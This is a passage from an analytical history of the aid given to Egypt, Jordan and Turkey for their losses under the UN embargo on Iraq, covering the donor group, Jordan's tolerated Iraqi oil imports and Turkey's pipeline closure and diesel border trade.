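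Losses and alignment together don't fully explain the aid. Neither Jordan nor Yemen joined the coalition, and both lost heavily, but donors found $1.3 billion for Jordan. One difference is that Jordan bordered Iraq and had a port with a road to Baghdad. If Jordan had stopped cooperating, the embargo would have leaked badly, while Yemen could do much less to help Iraq. This fits Henke's finding about payments to critical partners in military coalitions. Donors seem to have paid first for military support and second for control of the borders, with losses mainly affecting how they divided the rest.

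#### Countries outside the main three

By February 1991 the group had committed $3.1 billion to countries other than Egypt, Jordan and Turkey. Kennet asked whether any of this was reaching the poor countries whose workers had been sending money home from Kuwait. The minister named no recipients and replied that donors decided where their aid went.

World Bank officials had anticipated this problem. Ernest Stern, one of the Bank's senior managers, wrote on 19 September 1990 that funding for the three frontline states seemed adequate, but he shared a colleague's concern that the Bank should not appear interested only in them. He suggested holding a meeting in December or January to raise money for poorer countries, and asking Saudi Arabia and Kuwait to announce that their debtors could stop repaying for a year.

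Most of the money for these countries came from lenders. In its 1991 financial year, the World Bank committed an extra $1 billion at its ordinary rates and a smaller sum in very cheap loans. The IMF extended one of its lending schemes to cover higher oil bills and lost income from pipelines, canals, shipping and construction. Six of the 21 claimants and three other countries qualified for loans worth about $2.6 billion (1.9 billion special drawing rights, the IMF's accounting unit).

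Of the money raised in the crisis, IMF lending probably matched economic losses most closely, because countries qualified by showing a fall in income or a rise in costs. Bulgaria could get this money without sending troops, but had to repay it.

### Why the donor group was faster

The donor group announced its first $10.4 billion on 5 November 1990. The UN Secretary-General did not send the appeal for Bulgaria and the other early claimants until 23 January 1991. By 20 February the group's donors had paid $6.7 billion.

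Much of the difference arose because the UN examined claims before asking for money, while the US Treasury asked at once, using its own rough estimates. Errors in those estimates mattered less than they would have in a legal claim, because nobody had promised to cover an exact loss. The Treasury also reviewed the three economies continuously and could revise its figures as the crisis developed.

The Treasury also dealt with officials who could provide money, because the G7 had decided in September to handle the aid through finance ministries. The UN Secretary-General, by contrast, wrote to foreign ministers. Donors kept control of their own money, so they did not have to design a fund or negotiate voting rules. Japan was able to announce its $2 billion while it was still arguing with the United States about who would chair the meetings.

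The donors had stronger motives too. Iraq's army was on Saudi Arabia's border, and higher oil prices had given the Saudi government extra income. Japan depended heavily on Gulf oil and was under American pressure to contribute more. No government had a comparable reason to pay for Uruguay's lost exports, or for Romania's higher shipping costs three years later. A group with the same design might have raised very little without wealthy donors who felt threatened.

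Aid arranged through the UN could also be fast. In 1973 the Security Council sent a mission to Zambia, received its report and appealed for aid in under six weeks, and the donors covered that year's capital costs. The IMF was also reasonably quick. Mulford said it had already paid out $2.2 billion for higher oil costs by February 1991. Its managing director had predicted in September 1990 that emergency aid could start early in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aid OKd for Nations Hurt by Embargo*. The UN was slower in 1990 because it had to deal with 21 claims at once with few staff and no money of its own.

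Even the donor group was slower than its organisers had intended. Japan wanted to pay out its $600 million by the end of November, but it didn't announce the $83 million loan to Jordan until the second half of December. The European Community had offered about $2 billion in September but was still dividing up part of it after the fighting began.

### Why the money stopped before the sanctions did

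The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait at the end of February 1991. On 11 March the donor group met and agreed to keep following up its members' existing commitments. It also asked World Bank and IMF staff how to organise future aid to the region. Their paper, dated 29 March and held in the World Bank's *Moeen Qureshi Files* (1991), has little to do with sanctions. The staff recommended giving priority to countries that reform their economies, and warned that large transfers alone could make matters worse by weakening the incentive to reform.

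The paper proposes an umbrella group of donors and recipients that would collect pledges for perhaps three years at a time, with a separate group for each country and possibly a small common fund. This funding would have been more predictable than the emergency aid. But a country would have qualified by cutting its budget deficit or opening its markets, so a neighbour that enforced the embargo perfectly but ran its economy badly would have had low priority.

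The economic case for emergency aid had also weakened. Oil had become cheaper, and the World Bank found in its annual report for 1991 that the worst-affected countries had lost substantially less in 1990 than it had first projected, according to MEES's *Effects of Gulf Crisis not as Severe as First Expected* (1991). Countries hurt mainly by expensive oil no longer needed much help, but Jordan and the others that had traded heavily with Iraq still did, because the embargo remained. The President of the Economic and Social Council said in July 1991 that the embargo was still penalising them.

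The main donors had less to spend. MERIP calculated that the crisis had cost the Saudi treasury at least $27.9 billion in cash by the end of 1990, and expected the war and related costs to reach about $64 billion by August 1991. MEES's *GCC States Begin New Approach to Developing Country Aid in Middle East* (1991) reported that the Gulf states agreed in April to create their own development fund, with $5 billion in its first three years. Because Kuwait was free again, they needed the frontline states less urgently than they had in the autumn.

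Aid returned to its usual channels, and in July 1991 international donors promised Egypt $8 billion in development assistance. President Hosni Mubarak said only $1.6 billion of it was new, because donors were raising their commitments from $3.2 billion to $4 billion a year, according to MEES's *Mubarak Clarifies New Elements in $8bn Assistance Package* (1991).

The UN made one more attempt to raise money for the wider group of affected countries. Its development programme had set aside up to $4 million for them in February 1991, most of it restricted to studies, training and small projects. In December it called donors together to discuss a larger recovery plan. The donors welcomed the idea but made clear they would not provide more money, and the programme closed its Gulf task force in February 1992.

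Jordan's balance-of-payments support, the aid that most directly replaced lost foreign income, was concentrated in 1991, when it received $726 million. In 1992 its creditors granted it $1.2 billion in debt relief, and it agreed a new programme with the IMF. Jordan was still getting its oil from Iraq, but it was still expected to enforce the rest of the embargo.

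## Jordan's purchases of Iraqi oil

The emergency aid to Jordan declined after the Gulf War, but the country kept receiving cheap Iraqi oil until the invasion of 2003. Although Resolution 661 banned these purchases, members of the Security Council knew about them throughout and let them continue. Iraq was in effect compensating one of the states that enforced the sanctions against it.

In 1985 Iraq supplied about 20 per cent of Jordan's crude oil. By 1990 it supplied more than 85 per cent, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee, which relied mainly on Iraqi and UN records because Jordan gave it little information.

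### Looking for another supplier

Jordan accepted the embargo within days. In mid-August 1990 President George H. W. Bush offered King Hussein money if Jordan complied, and warned that American ships would stop trade passing through Jordan to Iraq. On 23 August Jordan's ambassador told the 661 Committee that "no State should be asked to commit economic suicide".

Jordan then set its terms for giving up Iraqi oil. It was importing 16 million barrels of crude a year at $16 a barrel. It wanted another supplier at the same price, and loans to pay for the oil at 3 per cent interest over 30 years, with no repayments for the first ten. Until then, it wanted permission to keep buying from Iraq. The request appears in *Report on Illegal Surcharges on Oil-for-Food Contracts* (2005), by the minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Jean Ripert's low estimate of the oil price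 for 1991 was $25 a barrel. At that price, selling to Jordan at $16 would have cost a supplier about $144 million a year, not counting the low-interest loans.

Saudi Arabia, the world's largest oil producer and also Jordan's neighbour, was the obvious alternative supplier. But relations between the two governments were deteriorating fast, and in September newspapers reported that the Saudis had halted oil supplies to Jordan in reprisal.

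In October Jordan told the UN that it would keep importing Iraqi oil until it had an alternative. It promised to send Iraq no money and instead deduct the value of the oil from a debt Iraq owed it. The 661 Committee neither approved the plan nor told Jordan to stop.

In late January 1991, during the air war against Iraq, American planes bombed five tanker trucks carrying oil to Jordan. Jordan's foreign minister said that the planes had killed four Jordanians and an Egyptian, and that Jordan had authorisation for the imports. The US State Department replied that the trade was a clear violation of the embargo and that the 661 Committee had never approved an exception. Less than four months later, the committee allowed the trade to continue, and the United States did not object.

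### The decision to "take note"

On 16 May 1991 Jordan wrote to the 661 Committee that it was having great difficulty finding a secure source of oil other than Iraq and intended to continue importing Iraqi oil. It repeated that the oil would pay off Iraqi debt, and offered to report the quantity, value and date of its imports every month. On 21 May the committee's chair suggested that, given Jordan's unique position, members "take note" of the imports until Jordan could arrange supplies from elsewhere. Nobody objected, and the minutes record no discussion of what "take note" meant.

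The ban still applied to Jordan because the committee had not granted an exemption, but it had not asked Jordan to stop either, so in practice Jordan could go on buying. The wording spared every member from having to approve or forbid the imports. Approval would have invited the same request from other countries that had relied on Iraqi oil, such as Romania, and a refusal might have ended Jordan's cooperation with the embargo.

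The committee also got very little in return. In a letter to Jordan the next day, the chair suggested that it keep looking for another supplier, but left out both of Jordan's promises, the debt repayments and the monthly reports.

Officials still disagreed about the decision more than a decade later. Most of the officials the Independent Inquiry Committee interviewed thought the 661 Committee had informally condoned the trade. A Portuguese official said "we closed our eyes politically". A few believed the Committee had approved the trade, while a German official repeatedly called the trade illegal.

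In June 1997 Jordan asked to import Iraqi oil by sea as well as by truck. France was willing to agree if Jordan submitted a detailed plan, arguing that the committee had already approved the imports "or at least had taken note" of them. The American representative answered that taking note did not imply approval, and doubted that the committee had the authority to approve such trade. Britain's representative warned that even considering the request would amount to tacit approval. The committee dropped the request, and Jordan went on importing by truck.

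### How Jordan paid

The two governments renewed their terms every year in a trade protocol, a written agreement on the volume, price and payment of the oil. Press reports usually put Jordan's crude imports in the early 1990s at about 50,000 barrels a day. With 33,000 of those free until 1993 and the rest at about $16, the average price would have been:

(33,000 × $0 + 17,000 × $16) / 50,000 = $5.44 a barrel

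From 1994 Iraq gave Jordan half the oil free and sold it the rest at a discount, on condition that Iraq's revenue stayed between roughly $200 million and $300 million. Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, said in 1997 that Iraq had taken goods and services in return for the free oil, so "free" may be the wrong word.

Jordan put the agreed value of the oil into an account at its own central bank. When Iraq bought soap from a factory in Amman, for example, it gave the factory a voucher. The factory took the voucher to the central bank, which paid the factory and deducted the sum from the account.

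Aid usually goes to the finance ministry, but the vouchers sent Jordan's oil payments directly to firms that sold to Iraq. The arrangement also kept the money inside Jordan, where officials could in principle see what Iraq was buying. The UN had no inspectors checking the goods that Jordan sent to Iraq in exchange for the oil, so it could not see what Iraq bought.

#### The debt that Iraq was supposed to be repaying

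Jordan said the oil only paid off an old debt, in which case Iraq would have gained no new purchasing power from it. In December 1993 Paul Conlon, an official in the UN's political department, estimated that the debt had been $238 million. Going by Jordan's own reports, the oil would have paid this off by April 1992, and deliveries after that were earning Iraq new income. Conlon later called the calculation highly speculative, but in January 1994 Jordan's prime minister confirmed the main point by saying that Jordan was paying for the oil with humanitarian goods.

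Iraq may even have been borrowing more. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), an American-sponsored team under Charles Duelfer, studied Iraqi government files after the invasion. Its *Regime Finance and Procurement* (2004) concluded that Iraq's debt to Jordan grew by $1 billion between 1991 and 1995, so Jordan must have been supplying goods on credit. But Aziz said in 1997 that Iraq owed Jordan nothing.

Conlon also found that Jordan was giving two parts of the UN different figures for the same oil. The table compares, in millions of dollars, the amounts Jordan reported to the 661 Committee with those it gave the UN's trade database and those in Iraqi sales records. The Independent Inquiry Committee collected all three sets of figures.

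| Year | Jordan's reports to the 661 Committee | Jordan's reports to the UN trade database | Iraqi sales records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 135 | 269 | 334 |
| 1992 | 256 | 426 | 472 |
| 1993 | 249 | 438 | 405 |
| 1994 | 373 | 407 | 378 |

Missing reports explain part of the gap in 1991 and 1992, but Jordan reported on every month of 1993 and still left out nearly $190 million. Conlon warned that any thorough researcher could find the discrepancy in public data, and that the 661 Committee was damaging its standing by accepting such reports without question. The chair and the American, British and French representatives received his memorandum, but the minutes record no discussion of it.

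Jordan stopped reporting in 1994. In March 1997, after several reminders, it sent figures for the missing years, and in April 1999 it sent figures for 1997 and 1998. It does not appear to have reported again.

#### The last protocols

In 2002 Jordan began paying for a small part of the oil with 60 per cent goods and 40 per cent cash. Between September 2002 and January 2003 its finance ministry and central bank paid about €5.1 million into an account that two senior officials of Iraq's State Oil Marketing Organization (SOMO) held at a commercial bank in Jordan. The sum was small compared with the rest of the trade, but Iraq could spend cash anywhere, whereas it could use the vouchers only with suppliers in Jordan. The 661 Committee did not know about the account.

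ISG's *Translations of Iraq's Bilateral Trade Protocols* includes the oil agreement for 2003, which the two governments signed in November 2002. Jordan was to pay the price that Iraq charged in Europe for crude from Basra, less 95 cents a barrel for transport. If the price rose above $20, Iraq would take 40 per cent off the part above $20. At a market price of $30, Jordan would therefore pay:

$30 − $0.95 − 0.4 × ($30 − $20) = $25.05 a barrel

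Saddam Hussein also granted Jordan $300 million for the year, to be deducted from its crude bill in monthly instalments of $25 million. The agreement covered about 4 million tonnes of crude, or roughly 30 million barrels, so the grant cut the price by another $10 a barrel, to about $15, half the market price.

The formula also protected Jordan when oil prices rose, because Jordan paid only 60 cents of each extra dollar above $20 a barrel. Fixed cash aid gives no such protection, so a donor trying to replace Iraq's offer would have had to pay more just as other oil importers were asking for help.

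### What Iraq earned

According to SOMO's records, Jordan received nearly $6 billion worth of oil and oil products between 1991 and April 2003, including nearly $4 billion from 1996 onwards. *Regime Finance and Procurement* gives a lower estimate of Iraq's earnings, $4.4 billion, with about $2 billion from 1991 to 1995, $730 million from 1996 to 1998 and $1.7 billion after that. The free barrels may account for some of the difference, since the larger figure is the value of the oil and the smaller is what Iraq got for it. The ISG also lacked complete data.

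The Duelfer Report called Jordan "the key to Iraq's financial survival" from August 1990 until oil-for-food exports began in December 1996. It estimated that Iraq gained about $400 million a year from Jordan in the early 1990s, half of it as Jordanian credit. That is only about 4 per cent of Iraq's national income in 1996, and it did not save ordinary Iraqis from poverty. Income per head fell from $2,304 in 1989 to $495 in 1995. But the government controlled this money and had few other ways to pay for imports, so the report's judgement seems right about the regime, even though the trade was far too small to support the country.

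Jordan became less important to Iraq once other neighbours began trading with it on a large scale. From 2000 until the war, Iraq earned about $1.4 billion from its protocols with Jordan and twice as much from Syria.

What Iraq bought with the money is much less clear. The ISG calculated that Iraq spent almost $4 billion in Jordan on local goods and re-exports, and still had $444 million in its trade account when the war began. Iraqi officials told the Independent Inquiry Committee that the oil had paid for only $451 million of Jordanian goods. Proper UN inspection at the land border might have settled the question.

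### Inspection at Aqaba

Jordan's port of Aqaba was a main route for goods entering Iraq. The naval force enforcing the embargo stopped suspect ships bound for Aqaba, and Jordan objected strongly. Jordan hired a British firm, Lloyd's Register, to inspect the cargo on land instead. The 661 Committee agreed, and inspections began in August 1994. Lloyd's had access to the whole port and worked around the clock.

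The committee paid little attention to the inspectors' findings. In 1995 Lloyd's reported that Jordan was letting food through to Iraq without first notifying the UN. At Britain's suggestion, the committee told Lloyd's to allow this. Jordanian customs officers also counted alcohol and tobacco as food. In November 2000 Lloyd's reported that since August it had released more than 700,000 bottles of whiskey and four million cigarettes to Iraq on that basis. The minutes record no objection.

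Jordan ended the contract at the end of 2000, saying it was hiring a cheaper firm. American and British diplomats said they would not welcome a gap in inspections. In March 2001 the committee's chair reported that Jordan had found a French company. By June he had heard nothing more, and the committee never raised the matter again.

### The tankers at Khor al-Amaya

In early 2003 Jordan bought Iraqi oil by sea, which the 661 Committee had declined to allow in 1997. Between mid-February and 19 March, on the eve of the American-led invasion, seven tankers loaded 7.7 million barrels at Khor al-Amaya, an Iraqi terminal in the Persian Gulf that the UN had not approved for exports. A Jordanian company chartered the ships under a power of attorney from Jordan's energy minister and paid Iraq about $54 million, or $7 a barrel. If Iraq had sold the oil lawfully, about $200 million would have gone into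 the UN account for civilian goods.

The naval force in the Gulf normally seized smugglers' barges that carried a tiny fraction of this amount. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found evidence that American officials knew about the tankers and let them pass. The American firm that arranged the charters asked the US government whether it objected. According to the firm's lawyer, a State Department official replied that her office knew about the tankers and had decided not to intervene. According to another note from the firm, an American officer with the naval force did not object to one of the ships sailing. The officer later told the Independent Inquiry Committee that he did not remember the matter.

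The firm had an obvious interest in showing that it had permission. But the ships kept sailing past the fleet even after the Wall Street Journal reported the first loading on 21 February, which is hard to explain unless someone had decided to let them pass.

Jordan said its protocol with Iraq covered the shipments. The Senate staff rejected this because the protocol provided for oil that Jordan would carry by truck and use itself. The price was also far too low to fit the protocol. With crude at about $26 a barrel, the protocol's formula would have given a price of about $12, even after the grant.

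Another explanation was that Jordan wanted a reserve in case the war cut off its supplies. Jordan did stop importing oil from Iraq for about two months after the fighting began. But at most one of the seven cargoes reached Jordan, and that one may have gone to Yemen instead. In June 2003 Jordan sold about 2.5 million barrels, a third of the oil, at $20.65 a barrel, and the buyer sent them to a refinery in Egypt. The sale brought in about $52 million, which covered almost the entire cost of Jordan's original purchase.

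The United States may have tolerated the deal as a favour to a government whose help it wanted during the war. Neither country has explained it, and in 2005 the State Department said only that American actions had been consistent with general policy.

Much of the payment probably never reached Saddam Hussein's government. It went into Iraqi accounts at the Bank of Jordan, and known transfers to Baghdad totaled €5 million. Another €59 million was still at the bank when a freeze took effect in May, though the officials who let the tankers through could not have counted on the money staying there.

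### Compensation that pays the target

Jordan had no other supplier in 1991, which is the usual defence of its oil purchases, but the reasons were political. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would not sell it to Jordan on terms Jordan could afford. Britain later asked the Saudis to offer Jordan a discount, and they refused. In August 1995, according to press reports, an American envoy tried to persuade Saudi Arabia and Kuwait to supply Jordan. Just before the 2003 war, those two countries and the United Arab Emirates showed that they could help by agreeing to give Jordan three months' worth of free oil.

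From December 1996 Jordan could also have bought Iraqi oil lawfully through the oil-for-food programme. It would have paid the market price, and the UN would have controlled the money. An American official told the Independent Inquiry Committee that nobody could expect Jordan to choose to pay more. By then Jordan's remaining problem was the cost of oil, which donors could have covered.

The United States gave Jordan at least $1.4 billion between 1991 and 2002, an average of about $120 million a year. Replacing Saddam's $300 million grant for 2003 would have meant more than tripling annual aid, and Jordan's exporters would still have lost sales to Iraq.

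Western officials also argued that Jordan was too poor and too important to the Middle East peace process for them to enforce the embargo strictly against it. The best evidence for this view is from August 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan and King Hussein gave him asylum. His defection led Iraq to disclose more about its weapons programmes, and by then such disclosure was the main purpose of the sanctions. If the embargo had bankrupted Jordan or driven it closer to Iraq, he might have had nowhere nearby to go.

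Jordan's record on the other sanctions was mixed but better than Syria's. Duelfer's team found that companies in Jordan helped Iraq obtain prohibited goods. But it described Syria as more willing than any other neighbour to let military goods through, and it reported that people inside the Syrian and Yemeni governments helped Iraq.

The main objection to the oil trade is that it compensated Jordan by paying Iraq. It also discouraged Jordan from fully enforcing the sanctions, because Iraq could withdraw its discount if Jordan enforced them more strictly. A donor, by contrast, can stop its aid if a neighbouring state stops enforcing the sanctions. After Kamel's defection, King Hussein publicly attacked Iraq's policies, but he said that he would not close the border and that he was looking for other oil in case of an emergency.

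The trade also cost Iraqi civilians money, at least in the later years. During the first eighteen months of oil-for-food, Iraq sold about as much oil as the UN allowed, so its sales to Jordan took little or nothing from the UN account. In 1998 the Security Council raised the limit to about $5.3 billion every six months, but Iraq sold only $3.0 billion of oil through the programme in the six months to November, according to figures collected by the Congressional Research Service. From then on, Iraq could often have sold through the UN the oil it sent to Jordan.

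Tolerating the purchases seems to me defensible until the end of 1996 and much harder to justify afterwards. Even in the early years, the 661 Committee could have required the monthly reports that Jordan had volunteered, limited the volume of oil and asked for a UN official to approve the vouchers. Jordan's central bank already held the money in a single account, and these controls would have cost donors almost nothing. Iraq might have refused to sell on those terms, as it refused the UN's first offer of supervised oil sales in 1991, and Jordan would then have been without oil. But there is no sign that the committee tried. The Independent Inquiry Committee concluded that the Security Council's inaction encouraged Iraq and its neighbours to put their illicit trade into formal agreements and expand it.

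### Discounted oil after the sanctions

Iraq sold Jordan oil on favourable terms before 1990 and has done so again since the sanctions ended, so evading the embargo was only one reason for the discount during the sanctions. Recent sales have been 10,000 to 15,000 barrels a day, compared with about 79,000 barrels of crude a day in 2002.

Iraq exported no crude to Jordan in the first four months of 2026 because the memorandum covering the sales had expired, a source at SOMO said in Shafaq News' *Iraq's oil exports to Jordan halted for 4th consecutive month* (2026). The source called the halt procedural and said in May that exports would resume once the two governments renewed the memorandum.

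## Turkey's losses and its border trade with Iraq

Turkey, like Jordan, bought Iraqi oil in breach of the embargo, and the United States tolerated it. But Turkey could have weakened the sanctions much more, because one of Iraq's two main export pipelines ran from Kirkuk in northern Iraq to Ceyhan on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. Turkey kept the pipeline closed for more than six years, until the oil-for-food programme began, and let truck drivers bring in much smaller amounts of diesel.

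### What the closure cost

Iraq earned about $11 billion from exports in 1989, nearly all of it from oil. Pipelines through Turkey and Saudi Arabia carried nearly 90 per cent of its crude, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The American government considered Turkey's help critical, and President Bush called President Turgut Özal at least three times before Turkey joined the embargo. Turkey closed the pipeline on 7 August 1990.

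Turkey immediately stopped earning transit fees. When the pipeline reopened in December 1996, the two countries set the fees at about $196 million a year, so the earlier annual loss was probably similar or larger. Turkey may recover some of it. In 2023 an arbitration tribunal ordered Iraq to pay Turkey about $500 million plus interest, mostly for pipeline fees going back to 1990, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Iraq Secures Major Victory in Long-Standing ICC Arbitration Against Turkey*. But the tribunal also ordered Turkey to pay Iraq about $2 billion in a later dispute over Kurdish oil, so Iraq's debt would only reduce what Turkey owes.

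Trade between Turkey and Iraq was worth $2.1 to $2.4 billion a year from 1987 to 1989. Iraq supplied about 60 per cent of Turkey's oil and bought 8 per cent of Turkey's exports. Turkey could buy oil elsewhere at a higher price, but its exporters, builders and hauliers had no comparable market nearby. The head of a trade chamber in the southern city of Gaziantep said Turkey had been selling Iraq more than $500 million of live animals a year, and that Iraq had also been Turkey's route to Gulf markets (Xinhua, *Turkey Suffers Heavy Economic Cost*, 2000).

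### How far the loss figures stand up

In September 1990 the US government expected Turkey to need $4.1 billion by the end of 1991. Turkey's own estimates later grew much larger. Newspapers printed other totals; *Sanctions on Iraq stir neighbors*, in The Christian Science Monitor, put lost trade at $40 billion. The table gives the claimed losses since August 1990 in billions of dollars, with the yearly averages they imply.

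| Date of estimate | Who made it | Claimed loss | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1996 | Turkish government | 27.3 | 4.6 |
| April 1999 | Turkish government | 35 | 4.0 |
| August 2000 | Economists cited by Xinhua | 80–100 | 8–10 |
| July 2001 | The Christian Science Monitor | 40 | 3.7 |
| July 2005 | Turkish officials | 50–60 | 3.9–4.7 |

All of these averages far exceed Turkey's entire trade with Iraq before the embargo. Even if all that trade had been pure profit, losing $2.4 billion a year until mid-1996 would have cost Turkey about $14 billion, roughly half of what it claimed. The Gaziantep official remembered the trade as almost $4 billion a year, nearly double the recorded amount. Ten years at that rate comes to $40 billion, so the newspaper's total may rest on a similar mistake.

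A rough calculation gives a much smaller loss. If half of the earlier trade was Turkish exports, those exports were worth about $1.1 billion a year. Turkey reported exporting $973 million to Iraq between 1990 and 1995, or about $0.16 billion a year, so it lost about $0.94 billion a year in sales. If imported materials made up 40 per cent of the value of those goods, the net loss was about $0.56 billion. Adding $0.2 billion in pipeline fees brings the total to nearly $0.8 billion a year. Lost building contracts, lost road haulage and costlier oil would raise this, but they would have to add about five times that amount to reach the government's average.

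Turkish officials could fairly answer that trade with Iraq would have grown after 1990, but the faster rise in losses is harder to explain. The official total rose by less than $3 billion a year between 1996 and 1999, then by $4 to $6 billion a year until 2003. The pipeline was open throughout, and after January 2000 Turkey also had its own oil agreement with Iraq.

The official total may also include losses from war and insecurity, such as lost tourism, that Boutros-Ghali's method would leave out. Tourism was earning Turkey $8 to $10 billion a year by 2003, according to a researcher quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Turkey weighs economic, political costs of a Gulf war*. A fall of only 5 per cent would have cost $400 to $500 million a year.

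### What Turkey received

Turkey was one of the three main recipients of the donor group's emergency aid. If it received a third of the $10.6 billion the group had paid by October 1991, its share was about $3.5 billion. That is less than one year of losses at the rate Turkey claimed in 1996, but more than four years of losses at the lower rate calculated above. However, some of the aid was loans, and the embargo lasted nearly thirteen years.

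Turkey also earned transit fees from oil exported through its pipeline under the oil-for-food programme. At $196 million a year, the fees would have come to about $1.2 billion by March 2003. Turkish firms could also sell civilian goods to Iraq through the programme, though in 1999 their government described the revenue as "negligible in alleviating Turkey's losses".

The United States also continued to give Turkey foreign aid. American and British aircraft patrolled northern Iraq from a base in Turkey, so the aid rewarded Turkey's military cooperation as well as its enforcement of the sanctions, and there is no way to tell how much was given for each.

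### Diesel by truck

After the 1991 war, Kurdish parties governed much of northern Iraq. The area was under both the UN embargo and a blockade by Baghdad, and it depended on aid trucks from Turkey. According to MERIP's *The Illegal Oil Trade Along Turkey's Borders* (2011), the drivers began filling up with extra diesel for the trip home and selling it in Turkey, and they later fitted bigger tanks. By the end of 1991, journalists were reporting as many as 600 fuel trucks a day.

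Iraqi officials sold the diesel to the Kurdish parties, which resold it to Turkish drivers near the border. In early 1995 the parties charged each truck $150 to cross. That January a newspaper reported that 500 people had died in fighting between the Kurdistan Democratic Party (KDP) and its main rival over the proceeds.

A Kurdish leader told a UN official that the KDP made $1 million a day from the trade. If 850 trucks crossed each day, as the press reported in the summer of 1998, a toll of $150 per truck would have raised only about $130,000 a day. Either the KDP also made a large markup on the fuel, or the leader exaggerated. But the income was clearly important to the KDP, whose Nechirvan Barzani called the trade his government's "sole financial source" in 1999.

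In July 1998 the Turkish government introduced a 15 per cent tax on the diesel and allowed filling stations to sell it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Turkey Shrugs Off U.N. Blockade of Iraq* (1998). A press report the year before had estimated that the smuggling cost Turkey $750 million a year, presumably in lost fuel tax. The government gave one company, one of whose owners said nobody could call them smugglers anymore, exclusive rights to distribute the fuel, amid allegations of cronyism and kickbacks.

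By then the trucks were carrying containers that held up to 2,000 gallons, or about 48 barrels, so 850 trucks could bring in about 40,000 barrels a day. The American government estimated 50,000 to 60,000.

In Kiziltepe, a town about 90 miles from the border, a spokesman for the truckers' association said that one person in ten worked in the diesel trade. Before the trade began, he said, unemployment had driven young men to join the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). The sanctions did not cause the PKK's war against the Turkish state, which began in 1984, but they may well have helped the group recruit. The Christian Science Monitor put the number of Turkish drivers at about 50,000 in 2001 and reported that the region had no other work for them. The diesel trade reached these people directly, which aid to the government in Ankara might not have done.

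Western diplomats in Turkey told the Los Angeles Times that the Clinton administration let the trade continue because it helped an ally that had suffered large losses. One described it as "small enough and local enough" not to hurt American policy on Iraq. The trade was small compared with Iraq's exports before the embargo, which earned $11 billion in 1989. The White House estimated the trade at about $100 million a year in 1998, and Reuters put it at $400 million in 1999. But Western officials believed that Saddam Hussein's sons controlled the Iraqi end, which would mean that his family also profited.

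### A request to be treated like Jordan

Turkey did not invoke Article 50 until 5 August 1996, six years after the embargo began. It asked the 661 Committee for permission to import Iraqi oil and suggested paying for it by reducing Iraq's debt to Turkey. Jordan had described the same arrangement in 1991, and the committee had "taken note" of it.

The committee put off its decision after three days and then kept postponing it. Members feared setting "a precedent for more generalized exceptions". In January 1997 the American representative said the request should wait until the oil-for-food programme was fully in place. The next month he proposed removing the request from the agenda. Turkey objected, so the committee kept the request on the agenda to show that it was responsive to countries' requests, but promised no action.

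In February 1998, France proposed a study of how the sanctions affected all of Iraq's neighbours. China and Bahrain agreed, but the United States and Britain did not. The American representative asked what use the study would be when the committee had no authority to grant Turkey an exemption. The committee dropped the idea that June.

Turkey renewed its request in April 1999, again with French support. The United States opposed even inviting Turkey's ambassador to speak. In April 2001 the American representative told the committee that a letter of refusal had already gone to Turkey, although the Independent Inquiry Committee later could not find one.

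The American argument about authority was weak, because the 661 Committee had taken note of Jordan's imports without needing any. It could have done the same for Turkey and asked for monthly reports. The worry about precedent was more serious. Turkey had a much larger economy than Jordan and depended less on Iraq, so accepting its request would have made it hard to refuse Romania or Syria.

### The yearly waivers

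The American government blocked formal permission for the trade at the United Nations but waived the penalty for it under US law. From 1991, that law barred aid to countries that did not comply with the Iraq sanctions, unless the president decided that the aid was in the national interest. The yearly waivers for Jordan and Turkey relied on this exception.

To issue a waiver, the State Department had to describe the breach and justify the aid in writing. On 21 December 1998 it acknowledged that Turkey was allowing in "a limited amount of diesel oil" and that Turkish trucks were taking goods into Iraq. It believed that most of the goods were humanitarian but admitted that others were not. The department's reasons for continuing the aid included Turkey's democratic government and its help with the air patrols. In a memorandum on Jordan dated the same day, the department conceded that Jordan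 was still importing Iraqi oil despite the UN ban. It cleared $196.6 million in aid, arguing that the aid would support Jordan's enforcement of the other sanctions.

A waiver was much easier to arrange than an exemption because no other government had to agree to it. The United States could also, in principle, refuse to renew it the following year. But the waiver left the trade outside UN control, so nobody limited how much oil crossed the border or inspected what Iraq bought with the money.

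Senators later disagreed about how much harm this had done. At a Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations hearing in November 2004, published as *How Saddam Hussein Abused the United Nations Oil-for-Food Program* (2005), Carl Levin said that the world had "winked at" Iraq's oil agreements with its neighbours, and that these had brought Iraq most of its illegal military equipment. But he argued that the sanctions had largely worked, since Iraq's military spending had fallen to a small fraction of its earlier level. Susan Collins was less forgiving, and quoted Charles Duelfer's finding that illicit revenue "drove the explosive growth in Iraq's military imports". Both can be right, because imports could grow very quickly from almost nothing and still leave the army far weaker than in 1990.

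### The 1999 proposal and the protocol of 2000

On 15 April 1999 Britain and the Netherlands proposed that the Security Council legalise the road trade and put it under UN supervision. Turkey would pay for the oil into a separate UN account, and Iraq would spend the money on humanitarian goods from Turkey. At the time, the oil-for-food programme set aside 30 per cent of Iraq's revenue for victims of the invasion of Kuwait. The new account would have had no such deduction, leaving more money for Turkish exporters.

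Russia complained of a small oil-for-food programme "for the benefit of Turkey" and feared that it would help northern Iraq break away. The Kurdish parties objected because they would lose their income. The UN was already spending part of Iraq's oil revenue on supplies for the Kurdish provinces, $6.1 billion worth by the end of the UN's oil-for-food programme, but the Kurdish authorities could not use those supplies to pay their staff or fighters. Barzani complained to Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that the draft did not replace the lost revenue.

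Turkey was also unhappy with the proposal. American officials had said in 1998 that Turkey favoured UN supervision, but a senior Turkish official had warned the Los Angeles Times that Turkish traders, the Kurds and "above all" the Iraqis would resist it. Britain and the Netherlands changed the draft in June to let Iraq and Turkey set their own price, but they still found too little support. They had withdrawn the proposal by December, when the Council adopted its next major resolution on Iraq.

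In January 2000 Turkey made its own trade protocol with Iraq. Turkey put 70 per cent of its payments into an account that Iraq used to buy Turkish goods. The other 30 per cent went through a bank in Lebanon to Iraq's central bank, where Saddam Hussein's government could spend it freely. Turkish exporters would have done better under the UN plan, which reserved all the money, apart from the costs of supervision, for their goods. But under the protocol Turkey avoided the inspections and a quarrel with Iraq, and Iraq could buy industrial goods that it could not have bought under the UN programme.

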